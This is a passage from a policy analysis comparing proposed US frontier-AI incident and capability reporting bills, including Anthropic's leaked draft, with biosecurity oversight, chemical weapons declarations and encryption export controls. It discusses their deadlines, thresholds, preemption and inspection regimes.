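Politico published a leaked copy of Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October 2026. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major safety incidents to Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). An outside evaluator would have to notify Commerce of an "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. This means a risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control will cause more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

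Under Anthropic's draft, the 72 hours would run from the end of the evaluator's assessment, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The FRONTIER Act counts from when the evaluator determines that the risk exists. An evaluator that discovered the danger in the third week of a two-month assessment could therefore wait more than a month longer to report it under Anthropic's draft.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. He cites Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. This is a serious weakness in a notification system, because the developer would choose the organisation that decides whether the government is notified. CNA reports, however, that Bullock called the proposal "pretty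 reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The draft would also require Commerce to persuade a federal judge before it could halt a model. The judge would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode complains that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. One answer is that the judge could act only on a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, so the evidence would already have to show that danger. Anthropic's experience in June is also a fair argument for involving a court, although it gives the company a strong interest in making such orders hard to obtain. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures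 and automated AI research.

Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and give the department the material it requested, which could include code, training data and model weights. They could not deploy a covered model without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

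This design needs no knowledge standard, because the developer's duty doesn't depend on what it believes about the model. It also gives companies a strong reason to answer. The main objection is that officials could delay a release indefinitely by asking for more material. A supporter could reply that release depends on the company's cooperation, not on the department's approval of the model, but that difference might matter little to a company waiting to launch. The bill would also do less to reveal unexpected capabilities, since a developer would only have to answer the questions officials thought to ask.

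### One finding under all four proposals

Suppose a very large developer discovers on 1 March that an unreleased model can break into well-defended hospital networks. It plans to release the model on 1 June and sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter. Its outside evaluator starts an assessment in April, determines on 20 April that the safeguards are inadequate and the danger is imminent, and finishes on 31 May. Suppose also that all four proposals are fully in force and cover the model.

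| Proposal | Who must report | What they must report | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developer to Commerce | The capability, when the developer found it and its known implications | 8 March |
| FRONTIER Act, summary | Developer to Commerce | Catastrophic risk from internal use, possibly without mentioning the capability | 31 March |
| FRONTIER Act, referral | Evaluator to Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk from inadequate safeguards | 23 April |
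| Anthropic's draft | Evaluator to Commerce | Imminent risk of a listed kind | 3 June |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developer to the Department of Energy | Whatever the department requests | No fixed date, but the developer must have complied before release on 1 June |

Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator's notice could arrive two days after the release. If the evaluator instead judged the danger serious but not imminent, neither 72-hour duty would apply. Commerce might then first learn of the capability from the developer's public report on the new model, which the FRONTIER Act requires by the day of release.

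Moran's bill would require the earliest notice, and the only one that doesn't depend on a set schedule, an evaluator's judgement or a government request. It also has the largest penalty for failing to report. A developer that first told Commerce on 1 June would be 85 days late and, at up to $2 million a day, could owe $170 million. Combining Moran's notice with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would give Commerce an early warning and a way to stop the release, though developers might then be less candid about what they found.

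The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill in Congress, deals with incidents and shutdowns.

### Whether federal law should replace state law

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would override state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Risk transparency includes disclosures to a state about a model's capabilities, so a state could not adopt its own version of Moran's seven-day notice, even though the FRONTIER Act would not require developers to give such notice. State attorneys general could, however, opt in to receive the federal summaries and incident reports, and could sue companies that failed to file them.

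The technology industry argues that companies need one national set of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, based on the association's assumption that AI would be adopted faster. The estimate is poor evidence about a bill that covers a few frontier developers, because it dates from November 2025 and concerns state AI laws in general.

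On 19 November 2026, Trahan announced a revision that would turn the clause into "floor preemption", meaning that the federal law would override only less protective state laws. The federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline, while a state could add a seven-day capability notice. But Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which law is more protective. A state law with faster notice but weaker audits would be hard to rank unless courts compared the two laws clause by clause. Trahan had published only a summary by the end of November, so it is too early to tell how the revision would handle this.

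Anthropic's draft would override state frontier laws too, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. This is hard to reconcile with the company's June framework, in which it opposed preemption unless the federal regime met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. Hashim reports that the company's head of federal affairs conceded that the draft's preemption language was "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, confirms that the company promised a revision.

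### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act, Moran's bill and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill had not become law, and Anthropic's proposal was still a company draft. The U.S. House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee in July. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the bill might be part of a package eligible for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and a member would have to introduce it again.

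*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. It cites Politico's account that Trahan may advance her revised bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, which could bring it closer to Moran's trigger for AI research.

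Even with a Democratic majority, supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto by President Trump. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Semafor reported in September on a separate Senate draft by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, which Cruz described as addressing catastrophic biological or nuclear risks. That description would not cover the cyber capabilities that prompted Trahan to act.

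Moran will be in the House minority from January, but he is one of three co-chairs of the new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus has more than two dozen members and plans to help write and advance AI bills, so it could give him a way to reintroduce his own.

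## Biosecurity as a precedent

Congress has not required AI developers to report dangerous capabilities, but the US government has had a similar requirement for biologists for over a decade. Its rules cover dual-use research, which is legitimate research that someone could also misuse. A scientist who expects an experiment to make a pathogen more dangerous must report it before anyone falls ill. The government issued the first of these rules in 2012, a few months after officials learned very late about two bird flu experiments.

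### The H5N1 experiments

Between 2003 and early 2012, about 600 people had confirmed infections with H5N1 avian influenza, and nearly 60% of them died. The virus did not spread easily between people, and two teams wanted to know which mutations might change that. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands altered H5N1 itself. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison combined it with H1N1, a flu virus that already spreads between people. Both made viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu.

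*Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both studies through subcontracts under an award for an influenza research centre. The danger was foreseeable when the studies were funded, since research that looks for mutations that help a lethal virus spread may find some. But Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the United States had no general policy for such research. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government, had proposed a review process in 2007. The proposal was still waiting for an official response in late 2011, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*

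Fouchier presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, and the NSABB received both teams' papers in October. Fauci (2012) testified in *Dual Use Research of Concern* that staff at the NIH institute he directed had heard about the results, recognised the problem and referred the manuscripts for review. He did not say when they first heard, so officials may not have known before the audience in Malta did. By then the viruses existed and the papers were written. The main decision left was whether to publish, and the NSABB could only advise on that.

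The board first recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods. In March 2012 it reversed itself, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. By then the researchers had clarified their data and intelligence officials had given a classified briefing. Acting chair Paul Keim told a Senate hearing that most members "pretty much had to take" the briefing on faith (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012).

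Experts at the hearing still disagreed about how dangerous the viruses were. Fauci stressed that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Thomas Inglesby, who ran a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, answered that Fouchier's virus did kill ferrets when researchers put it into their windpipes. Earlier notice would have let officials debate this while they could still change the experiments, though it would not have settled the disagreement. Keim said that if he could do it again, the review would happen "long before it ever came to the Board".

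### An agent and an effect

The U.S. Government's *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) told federal agencies to look for such projects among the research they funded. It combined two lists. The first named 15 agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic avian influenza. The second named seven effects that an experiment might have:

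- making the agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or a vaccine against it;
- making it resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a host population more susceptible;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent from the first list.

A project needed a review if it used a listed agent and produced, aimed to produce or could reasonably be expected to produce a listed effect. Reviewers then decided whether it was "dual use research of concern", meaning that someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. Checking whether an agent is listed takes a minute, but assessing the effects and the potential for misuse needs expert judgement.

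The combined test picked out few enough projects for officials to examine each one closely. When Fauci's institute applied it to 381 outside grants and contracts, it found 10 of concern, seven of them on influenza. It found none among 404 projects by its own scientists.

The U.S. Government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014) extended oversight of such research to universities and other institutions from September 2015. Researchers had to refer a project to a review committee of at least five people as soon as it involved a listed agent, and again if a listed effect appeared. The example below assumes that a researcher sees an unexpected effect on 1 March and that the committee takes two months to decide that the research is of concern.

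| Step | Deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher refers the project to the committee | As soon as the effect appears | 1 March |
| Committee completes its review | None | 1 May |
| Institution notifies the funding agency | 30 days after the review | 31 May |
| Institution sends a draft plan for reducing the risk | 90 days after the committee's decision | 30 July |
| Agency finalises the plan | 60 days after receiving the draft | 28 September |

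The agency hears about the result after 91 days, compared with the seven days allowed in Representative Moran's AI bill. The weak point is that the committee has no deadline for deciding whether the work is of concern. The institution has a good reason to be quick once the committee has decided that it is, because the research should then stop until the agency approves a plan, but it has much less reason to hurry before that.

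The notice was short. It identified the grant, the lead researcher and the agent, and explained why the committee expected a listed effect. The institution had to send it even if the committee had concluded that the project was not of concern, and the agency could disagree with that conclusion. An AI law could similarly require developers to report models that came close to a danger threshold and explain why they decided the models had not crossed it. Officials would then see some of the judgements that companies now make alone.

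Epstein concludes that these policies would have caught the H5N1 research when the scientists first proposed it, because they listed both the virus and greater transmissibility. This is clearer for Fouchier's work than for Kawaoka's. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) explains that the institutional policy covered only work directly involving unweakened forms of the listed agents. The office had asked whether to cover genes taken from those agents too, but decided not to. Kawaoka's university might have argued that his hybrid, which was built on H1N1, was not a listed agent.

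### Registration and prior approval

All 15 agents also come under the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run together. A laboratory must register before it possesses, uses or transfers a select agent. Inspectors visit laboratories, and the Justice Department helps screen staff. The programme is based on statute, so it applies to private companies as well as universities, and possessing a select agent without registering is a crime.

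A laboratory also needs government approval before starting a few "restricted experiments", which is a stronger requirement than a duty to notify. The main examples are giving an agent resistance to a useful drug when it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally, and building DNA that carries the genes for the most lethal toxins. But making a virus spread more easily was not on the restricted list in 2011, so the rule would not have stopped the H5N1 experiments.

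According to Fauci, inspectors had visited both the Wisconsin and Dutch laboratories several times and found that they followed recommended safety and security practices. The inspectors examined how the laboratories handled dangerous viruses, but a laboratory can handle a virus safely while making it more dangerous. A comparable AI rule would register everyone who holds the weights of a dangerous model. This would help prevent theft, but officials would still need a separate notification duty to learn what new models could do.

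### Declarations between governments

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures. These now cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks and vaccine factories, among other things. In most years fewer than half of the members filed declarations, but in the early 2020s roughly 100 of about 185 did.

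Nobody verifies the declarations. Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, the convention has no inspectors, and talks on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The Soviet Union took part in the first exchanges in the late 1980s without declaring the huge secret weapons programme it was running. The declarations may still help honest governments reassure one another, but they are a poor model for finding dangers that someone wants to hide. They also mostly describe facilities and programmes, so a laboratory's alarming new result might never appear in one.

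### From a list of agents to a list of effects

The list of 15 agents was easy to apply, and most laboratories could quickly see that it did not cover their work. It also soon became outdated. It included no coronaviruses, though one of them, SARS, had caused an international outbreak in 2003. Twenty-three days after releasing the 2014 policy, the White House paused funding for some research on influenza, SARS and MERS, another coronavirus, after safety lapses at government laboratories. The Department of Health and Human Services had a similar problem with a separate framework for research on H5N1 bird flu, which it issued in February 2013. Another bird flu, H7N9, began killing people in China that year, but the department did not add it until August.

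During the consultation on the 2014 policy, one commenter suggested dropping the list of agents and relying on the seven effects alone. The government kept the list because reviewing dual-use research was new to many institutions. Other commenters objected to having scientists judge the effects of their own work, partly because such judgements are subjective. A few warned that institutions might reach inconsistent decisions.

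A May 2024 policy brought dual-use research and work on potential pandemic pathogens under one set of rules. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. That deadline passed without a new policy, as Reason (2025) reported in September. The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It was released on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

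The new policy drops the list of 15 and applies almost the same seven effects to any biological agent, if the research could have "significant negative societal consequences". Research that seeks or achieves such an effect, or has a substantial risk of achieving it, counts as dangerous gain-of-function research, and the government will not fund it. Research that could have such an effect needs review by an independent federal body before it can receive funding.

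The policy would now cover a new coronavirus from the day of its discovery, but scientists have to make harder judgements. Its definition of "potential" helps a little. Experts must expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely", though two committees could still disagree about whether a 3% chance is trivial. This standard lies between the two that are problematic for AI, "knows" and "cannot rule out". Under a similar standard, an AI developer would not automatically have to report a model for saturating an easy test, but would have to report strong but incomplete evidence without waiting for certainty.

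If funded research "may meet" the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. If the research only appears to have the potential to meet it, the scientist should also stop and inform the agency, but the policy sets no deadline in hours. A scientist with a surprising result must therefore quickly decide which description applies. A similar 24-hour rule for AI would have required OpenAI to halt work on GPT-6 Astra and to give notice by 7 August, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level.

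The halt gives officials time to act, but it also discourages reporting. The 2014 policy stressed that research of concern could generally go ahead, whereas a scientist who reports dangerous gain-of-function research today gives the government a reason to end the project. The current policy counters this with penalties. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such research can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding. Moran's bill is instead meant to encourage candour by limiting how agencies can use a report.

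The policy also allows checks on people who report nothing. Scientists applying for federal life-science funding must state in writing whether their work meets the definitions, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. California's SB 53 has no equivalent for AI developers. Even a modest audit rate would make it riskier for a company to claim it had found no serious danger.

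As of December 2026, the change is still under way. The policy called for the review body by 18 October and guidance for institutions by 17 November. By 16 January 2027, agencies must write the new terms into grants and contracts, and institutions must set up their committees. The 2025 order's suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous work continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the reviews are in place.

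### Research without federal money

These policies work mainly as conditions of federal funding. The 2014 policy covered some privately funded work, because an institution that took federal life-science money and used a listed agent had to report all its relevant research. The institution reported projects without federal funding to NIH. The 2026 policy also requires funded institutions to report such projects, but only once a year. A company that takes no federal money is merely "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures.

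Officials have known about this gap from the start. Daniel Gerstein of the Department of Homeland Security told the 2012 hearing that private funding and foreign laboratories put much of this research beyond direct US control. Epstein writes that covering private work would require new legislation or new regulations under existing statutes, and the 2026 policy also calls for further legislation. The gap would be much larger in AI, where the leading developers depend on investors and customers instead of research grants. The Select Agent Program is the better precedent because it shows that Congress can impose duties directly on private laboratories.

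The 2026 policy also largely does not cover AI models that design pathogens. It applies if someone seeks federal funding to make a dangerous agent that was designed with the help of a computer. But it does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy calls for monitoring AI without banning its use in hazardous biological projects. A private company could therefore train a model that designs more transmissible viruses without having to notify the government under this policy, even if the company's own tests showed that the designs were likely to work.

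## Chemical arms control as a precedent

Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors who can check what governments declare. Members must declare ordinary commercial plants as well as weapons if the plants' products or equipment could help someone make a chemical weapon, even if the owner has no plan to make one. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, receives the declarations and sends the inspectors.

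Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives members the right to make and use toxic chemicals for any purpose the treaty does not prohibit (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*). In return, they must make declarations every year and let inspectors in, because no one can tell from a chemical alone how it will be used. Factories use phosgene to make plastics, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. An AI model that finds software flaws presents much the same problem, since it can help someone repair a network or attack it.

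### Three schedules and a fourth category

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* describes Schedule 1 as chemicals that have been used as weapons, or easily could be, and have few if any peaceful uses. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with more commercial uses, including precursors, which are ingredients someone could use to make a weapon. The more commercial use a chemical has, the larger the amount that triggers a declaration.

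| Category | Example | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Over 100 grams in total | Over 100 grams in total |
| Schedule 2, most dangerous | BZ, an incapacitating drug | Over 1 kilogram | Over 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | PFIB, a toxic gas | Over 100 kilograms | Over 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Thiodiglycol | Over 1 tonne | Over 10 tonnes |
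| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Most other carbon compounds | Over 200 tonnes in total, or over 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes |

Producing, processing and consuming a Schedule 2 chemical each count as a separate activity, but only production counts for Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals. Companies must declare past and expected production of scheduled chemicals, while the list of plants producing unscheduled ones covers only the previous year.

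Schedule 1 chemicals have the strictest advance notice requirement. The US rules in BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 1 Chemicals* require a company that wants to start making more than 100 grams a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals to notify BIS at least 200 days beforehand and include a detailed technical description of the facility. The treaty requires the government to notify the OPCW 180 days ahead, so officials have 20 days to pass the notice on. The facility counts as approved unless BIS tells the company otherwise within 30 days. This arrangement falls between a duty to notify and a licence, because the government can object but can't delay the plant by failing to answer.

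The last row of the table is the closest to an AI compute threshold. The plants it covers may never have handled a listed chemical. The requirement is meant to identify facilities "capable of producing chemical warfare agents or precursors", according to a US regulatory notice reproduced in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. The threshold is lower for phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine because nerve agents and mustard gas contain them, so a plant that already works with these elements has some of the relevant equipment and experience. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, plants file a brief declaration with the site's name, owner, location and main activities, the approximate number of plants, and a range for its output, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

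### A thiodiglycol plant

Thiodiglycol is a solvent used in inks and dyes, and also a precursor of mustard gas. Suppose an American company that has never declared a site plans to make 12 tonnes of it in 2027. That exceeds the one-tonne threshold for declaration and the ten-tonne threshold for inspection in BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 2 Chemicals*. The company must declare its plans to BIS by 3 September 2026, almost four months before 2027 begins. It must submit a certification form and Forms 2-1, 2-2, 2-3, 2-3A, 2-3C and A.

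In the summer of 2027 the company decides to raise the year's output to 15 tonnes and start the extra production on 1 August. An increase of 20% or more needs a new declaration 15 days before it begins. So does adding another Schedule 2 chemical above its threshold, or moving the start or end date by more than three months.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | Company declares to BIS that it expects to make 12 tonnes in 2027 |
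| 2 November 2026 | Deadline for the US government to declare the plan to the OPCW |
| 17 July 2027 | Company declares the increase to 15 tonnes |
| 3 September 2027 | End of the year in which the site is subject to its first inspection |
| 28 February 2028 | Company declares what it actually made in 2027 |
| 30 March 2028 | Deadline for the US government to declare that figure to the OPCW |

BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* describes what happens if the OPCW selects the plant. The OPCW must give at least 48 hours' notice before arriving, and American officials pass the notice to the company within six hours if they can. If the company does not consent within four hours of receiving it, BIS will seek a warrant. The inspectors have up to 96 hours to look at reaction vessels and storage tanks, interview staff, read records and take samples. They check that the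 plant has made no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical, that its figures are right and that none of the thiodiglycol is missing. They also assess how easily the plant could switch to making weapons, which helps the OPCW decide how often to return, up to twice a year.

If the company had planned to make eight tonnes, it would have had to declare the plant but would not have faced routine inspection. At 900 kilograms, it would not have had to declare the plant. The threshold applies separately to each plant and each activity, so two plants on the same site could make a total of 1.8 tonnes without a declaration if each made 900 kilograms.

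Mixtures complicate the count further, because a chemical in a mixture counts only if its concentration is high enough. BIS gives the example of a plant that makes 800 kilograms of pure thiodiglycol and another 300 kilograms in a mixture. The plant must declare the full 1,100 kilograms if the mixture is 32% thiodiglycol, but at 25% the 300 kilograms don't count and the plant stays under the threshold. AI law has similar gaps, such as the European rule that doesn't count the compute used to train a teacher model.

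A plant must also keep filing after its output falls, so one that exceeds the threshold in 2027 must file for 2028 and 2029 even if it makes nothing in those years.

### Inspections and their limits

Before the covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year, with roughly 5,000 sites worldwide open to inspection. On average, a site was inspected about once in twenty years, though Schedule 1 and 2 sites were inspected much more often than plants making unscheduled chemicals.

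The treaty keeps the odds of inspection low in countries with the largest chemical industries. Each year, a country's Schedule 3 and unscheduled-chemical sites together can receive no more than three inspections plus 5% of the number declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can therefore have eight inspections, or one for every 12 or 13 sites, while a country with 1,000 can have only 20, or one for every 50. The OPCW chooses the unscheduled sites at random, with some weighting for geography and for what it knows about each one, so a company can't be sure that it will avoid inspection.

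For more serious suspicions, a member can ask for a challenge inspection of another member. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, lists the authority to hold such inspections among the measures that played "crucial roles" in making those agreements effective. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that nobody has ever carried one out. An unused power may still deter cheating, but it is impossible to tell from the chemical record how much. The lack of inspections may also mean that governments find it politically difficult to accuse one another, in which case a similar power in an AI agreement could also go unused.

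Syria's declaration is the clearest example of one that failed. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. OPCW experts then found gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration, and traces of undeclared agents. Syria amended the declaration repeatedly, but the OPCW still could not call it accurate and complete. In 2017 a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations held the Syrian government responsible for another sarin attack, in Khan Shaykhun. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

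This case mainly tests the duty to declare weapons, which comes under a different article from the duty to declare commercial plants. It is still relevant to any system that starts with the declarant's own account. Inspectors could compare the false declaration with their samples, and the contradictions became evidence against the government. But exposing the lie did not stop the attacks, and the inspectors could not force the government to tell the truth.

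### The Novichok delay

The schedules can also fail when every declaration is accurate, because they can omit a dangerous chemical. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov had revealed the programme's existence in the early 1990s, but the schedules still did not list the agents at the time of the attack.

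Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect. The change came into force in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack and more than 25 years after the first public warnings. OPCW (2020) explained that the existing Schedule 1 rules would apply to the new entries, including 180 days' notice of a new facility.

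Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal because the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, whether or not a schedule lists it. The agents' absence from the schedules affected only the treaty's warning system. A laboratory could have made them for research without triggering a Schedule 1 declaration.

An AI law with a fixed list of dangerous capabilities could have the same problem. Representative Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department add to its list by regulation. The department should be able to do this faster than 193 member governments, though it could still wait for an attack before acting.

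### What carries over to AI

Several writers on AI governance propose borrowing from the OPCW. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Ramiah and colleagues, who regard the OPCW's control of precursors as a strong analogy for governing computing power. Advanced chips resemble precursors in some useful ways. A developer needs a great many chips to train a frontier model, officials can count them, and most of their uses are harmless.

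*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes copying most of the system, with monitoring built into chips, secure records of the computation they perform, logs from cloud providers tied to customers' identities, audits of major data centres, and challenge inspections of sites suspected of exceeding a compute threshold. It argues that the OPCW's several layers of checks make a weapons programme hard to hide. Syria's record is a reason to doubt this, although its programme might have been larger without inspectors.

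Four parts of the chemical system could work in AI law without a treaty. The first is the gap between the declaration and inspection thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals. If the EU kept its notification threshold at 10^25 operations and inspected developers only above 10^26, it would receive at least 33 notices but have only two models to inspect, based on Epoch AI's estimates for mid-2025. A low threshold is easier to defend when developers who cross it only have to file paperwork, though small but dangerous models would still escape inspection.

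The chemical rule's duty to report changed plans would have improved BIS's 2024 draft rule for AI, which let companies wait until their next quarterly filing to report a newly planned training run. Under the chemical rule's 15-day notice, a company starting a run on 1 May would have had to tell BIS by 16 April. BIS has administered this kind of deadline for chemical companies for years, so it would not have been a new kind of burden for the agency.

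Chemical companies also have stronger assurances that their secrets will be protected. BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 3 Chemicals* states that the government combines companies' import and export reports and sends the OPCW only national totals. If a company files a declaration it was not required to file, BIS returns it and keeps no copy. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis* notes that the treaty's annex on confidential information is as binding as its main articles. An AI agency could adopt the rule on unnecessary filings quite easily, and it might make developers more willing to report a model they were unsure about. But the agency would then lose some of the near-miss reports that the 2014 biosecurity policy was designed to collect.

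Finally, laboratories may analyse samples from a company's inspection only to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals, unless everyone agrees otherwise. This keeps the rest of the company's recipe confidential. With good enough technical means, an inspector of a data centre could similarly confirm how much computing a training run had used without seeing the model's design or training data.

### Where the comparison breaks down

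Inspectors can detect missing chemicals by comparing a plant's records with its stock, but this method doesn't work for copied AI models. If a thiodiglycol plant makes 12 tonnes, sells nine and uses two and a half, it should have half a tonne in its tanks. If an inspector finds only 200 kilograms, somebody has to explain where the other 300 went. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing, and can make a thousand more copies without buying any of the chips needed for the original training. Counting chips can warn officials that someone is about to build a powerful model, but it gives them little information about who has the model afterwards.

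Compute thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve, because the same amount of compute can then train a more capable model. The treaty's thresholds have not had this problem, since a tonne of thiodiglycol yields no more mustard gas today than it did in 1997.

Chemists also usually know what they are making, and a laboratory can test a sample for sarin with a fairly clear result. Tests of AI capabilities are seldom as clear. An AI inspector could verify a declared number of operations with some confidence, but could not verify in the same way a declaration that a model was harmless.

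These differences favour using chemical-style declarations for chips, data centres and planned training runs, with a separate duty to report what the finished model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also cites Vermeer's comparison of AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which found that none of them fitted AI perfectly. Encryption is the most useful of these comparisons for a stolen model, because people can also copy encryption software across a border in seconds.

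## Export controls as a precedent

The US government has regulated exports of encryption software for decades. Before a company sends a product abroad, export law requires it to determine what the product can do and, for more sensitive products, to notify the government. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that surveyed AI developers in 2024, administers the rules for commercial products.

An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, which describes items by technical features such as a chip's speed. The exporter decides which entry, if any, fits its product, and can ask BIS for a ruling if unsure. The entry and the destination largely determine whether the exporter needs a licence. BIS can fine a company for misclassifying a product even if the mistake was honest, so a company with a borderline product has good reason to ask for a ruling.

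### What encryption exporters must report

The main encryption entry covers products that use a long enough key to keep data confidential. A key is a secret number, and an n-bit key has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. When both sides share one key, the entry covers products with keys longer than 56 bits. A 56-bit key has about 7.2 × 10^16 possible values, while the 128-bit keys in common use have about 3.4 × 10^38.

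Engineers can read the key length off a design document, whereas OpenAI needed weeks of testing to decide whether GPT-6 Astra had crossed a threshold. But the encryption threshold has become outdated too. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. Almost every product now uses longer keys, including ordinary phones and web browsers, so the threshold no longer separates sensitive products from harmless ones.

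BIS sorts encryption exports mainly through an exemption called License Exception ENC, with lighter rules for published code and for mass-market products, which are sold to the general public.

| Product | What the company sends | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Most mass-market products, such as phones | Nothing since March 2021 | None |
| Less sensitive business products, and many mass-market components | Self-classification report | 1 February of the following year |
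| More sensitive products, such as network infrastructure | Classification request, plus sales reports for many of them | Request 30 days before most exports; sales reports by 1 February and 1 August |
| Published source code with standard encryption | Nothing since March 2021 | None |
| Published source code with non-standard encryption | Email with the code's internet address or a copy | Before the code is free of export controls |

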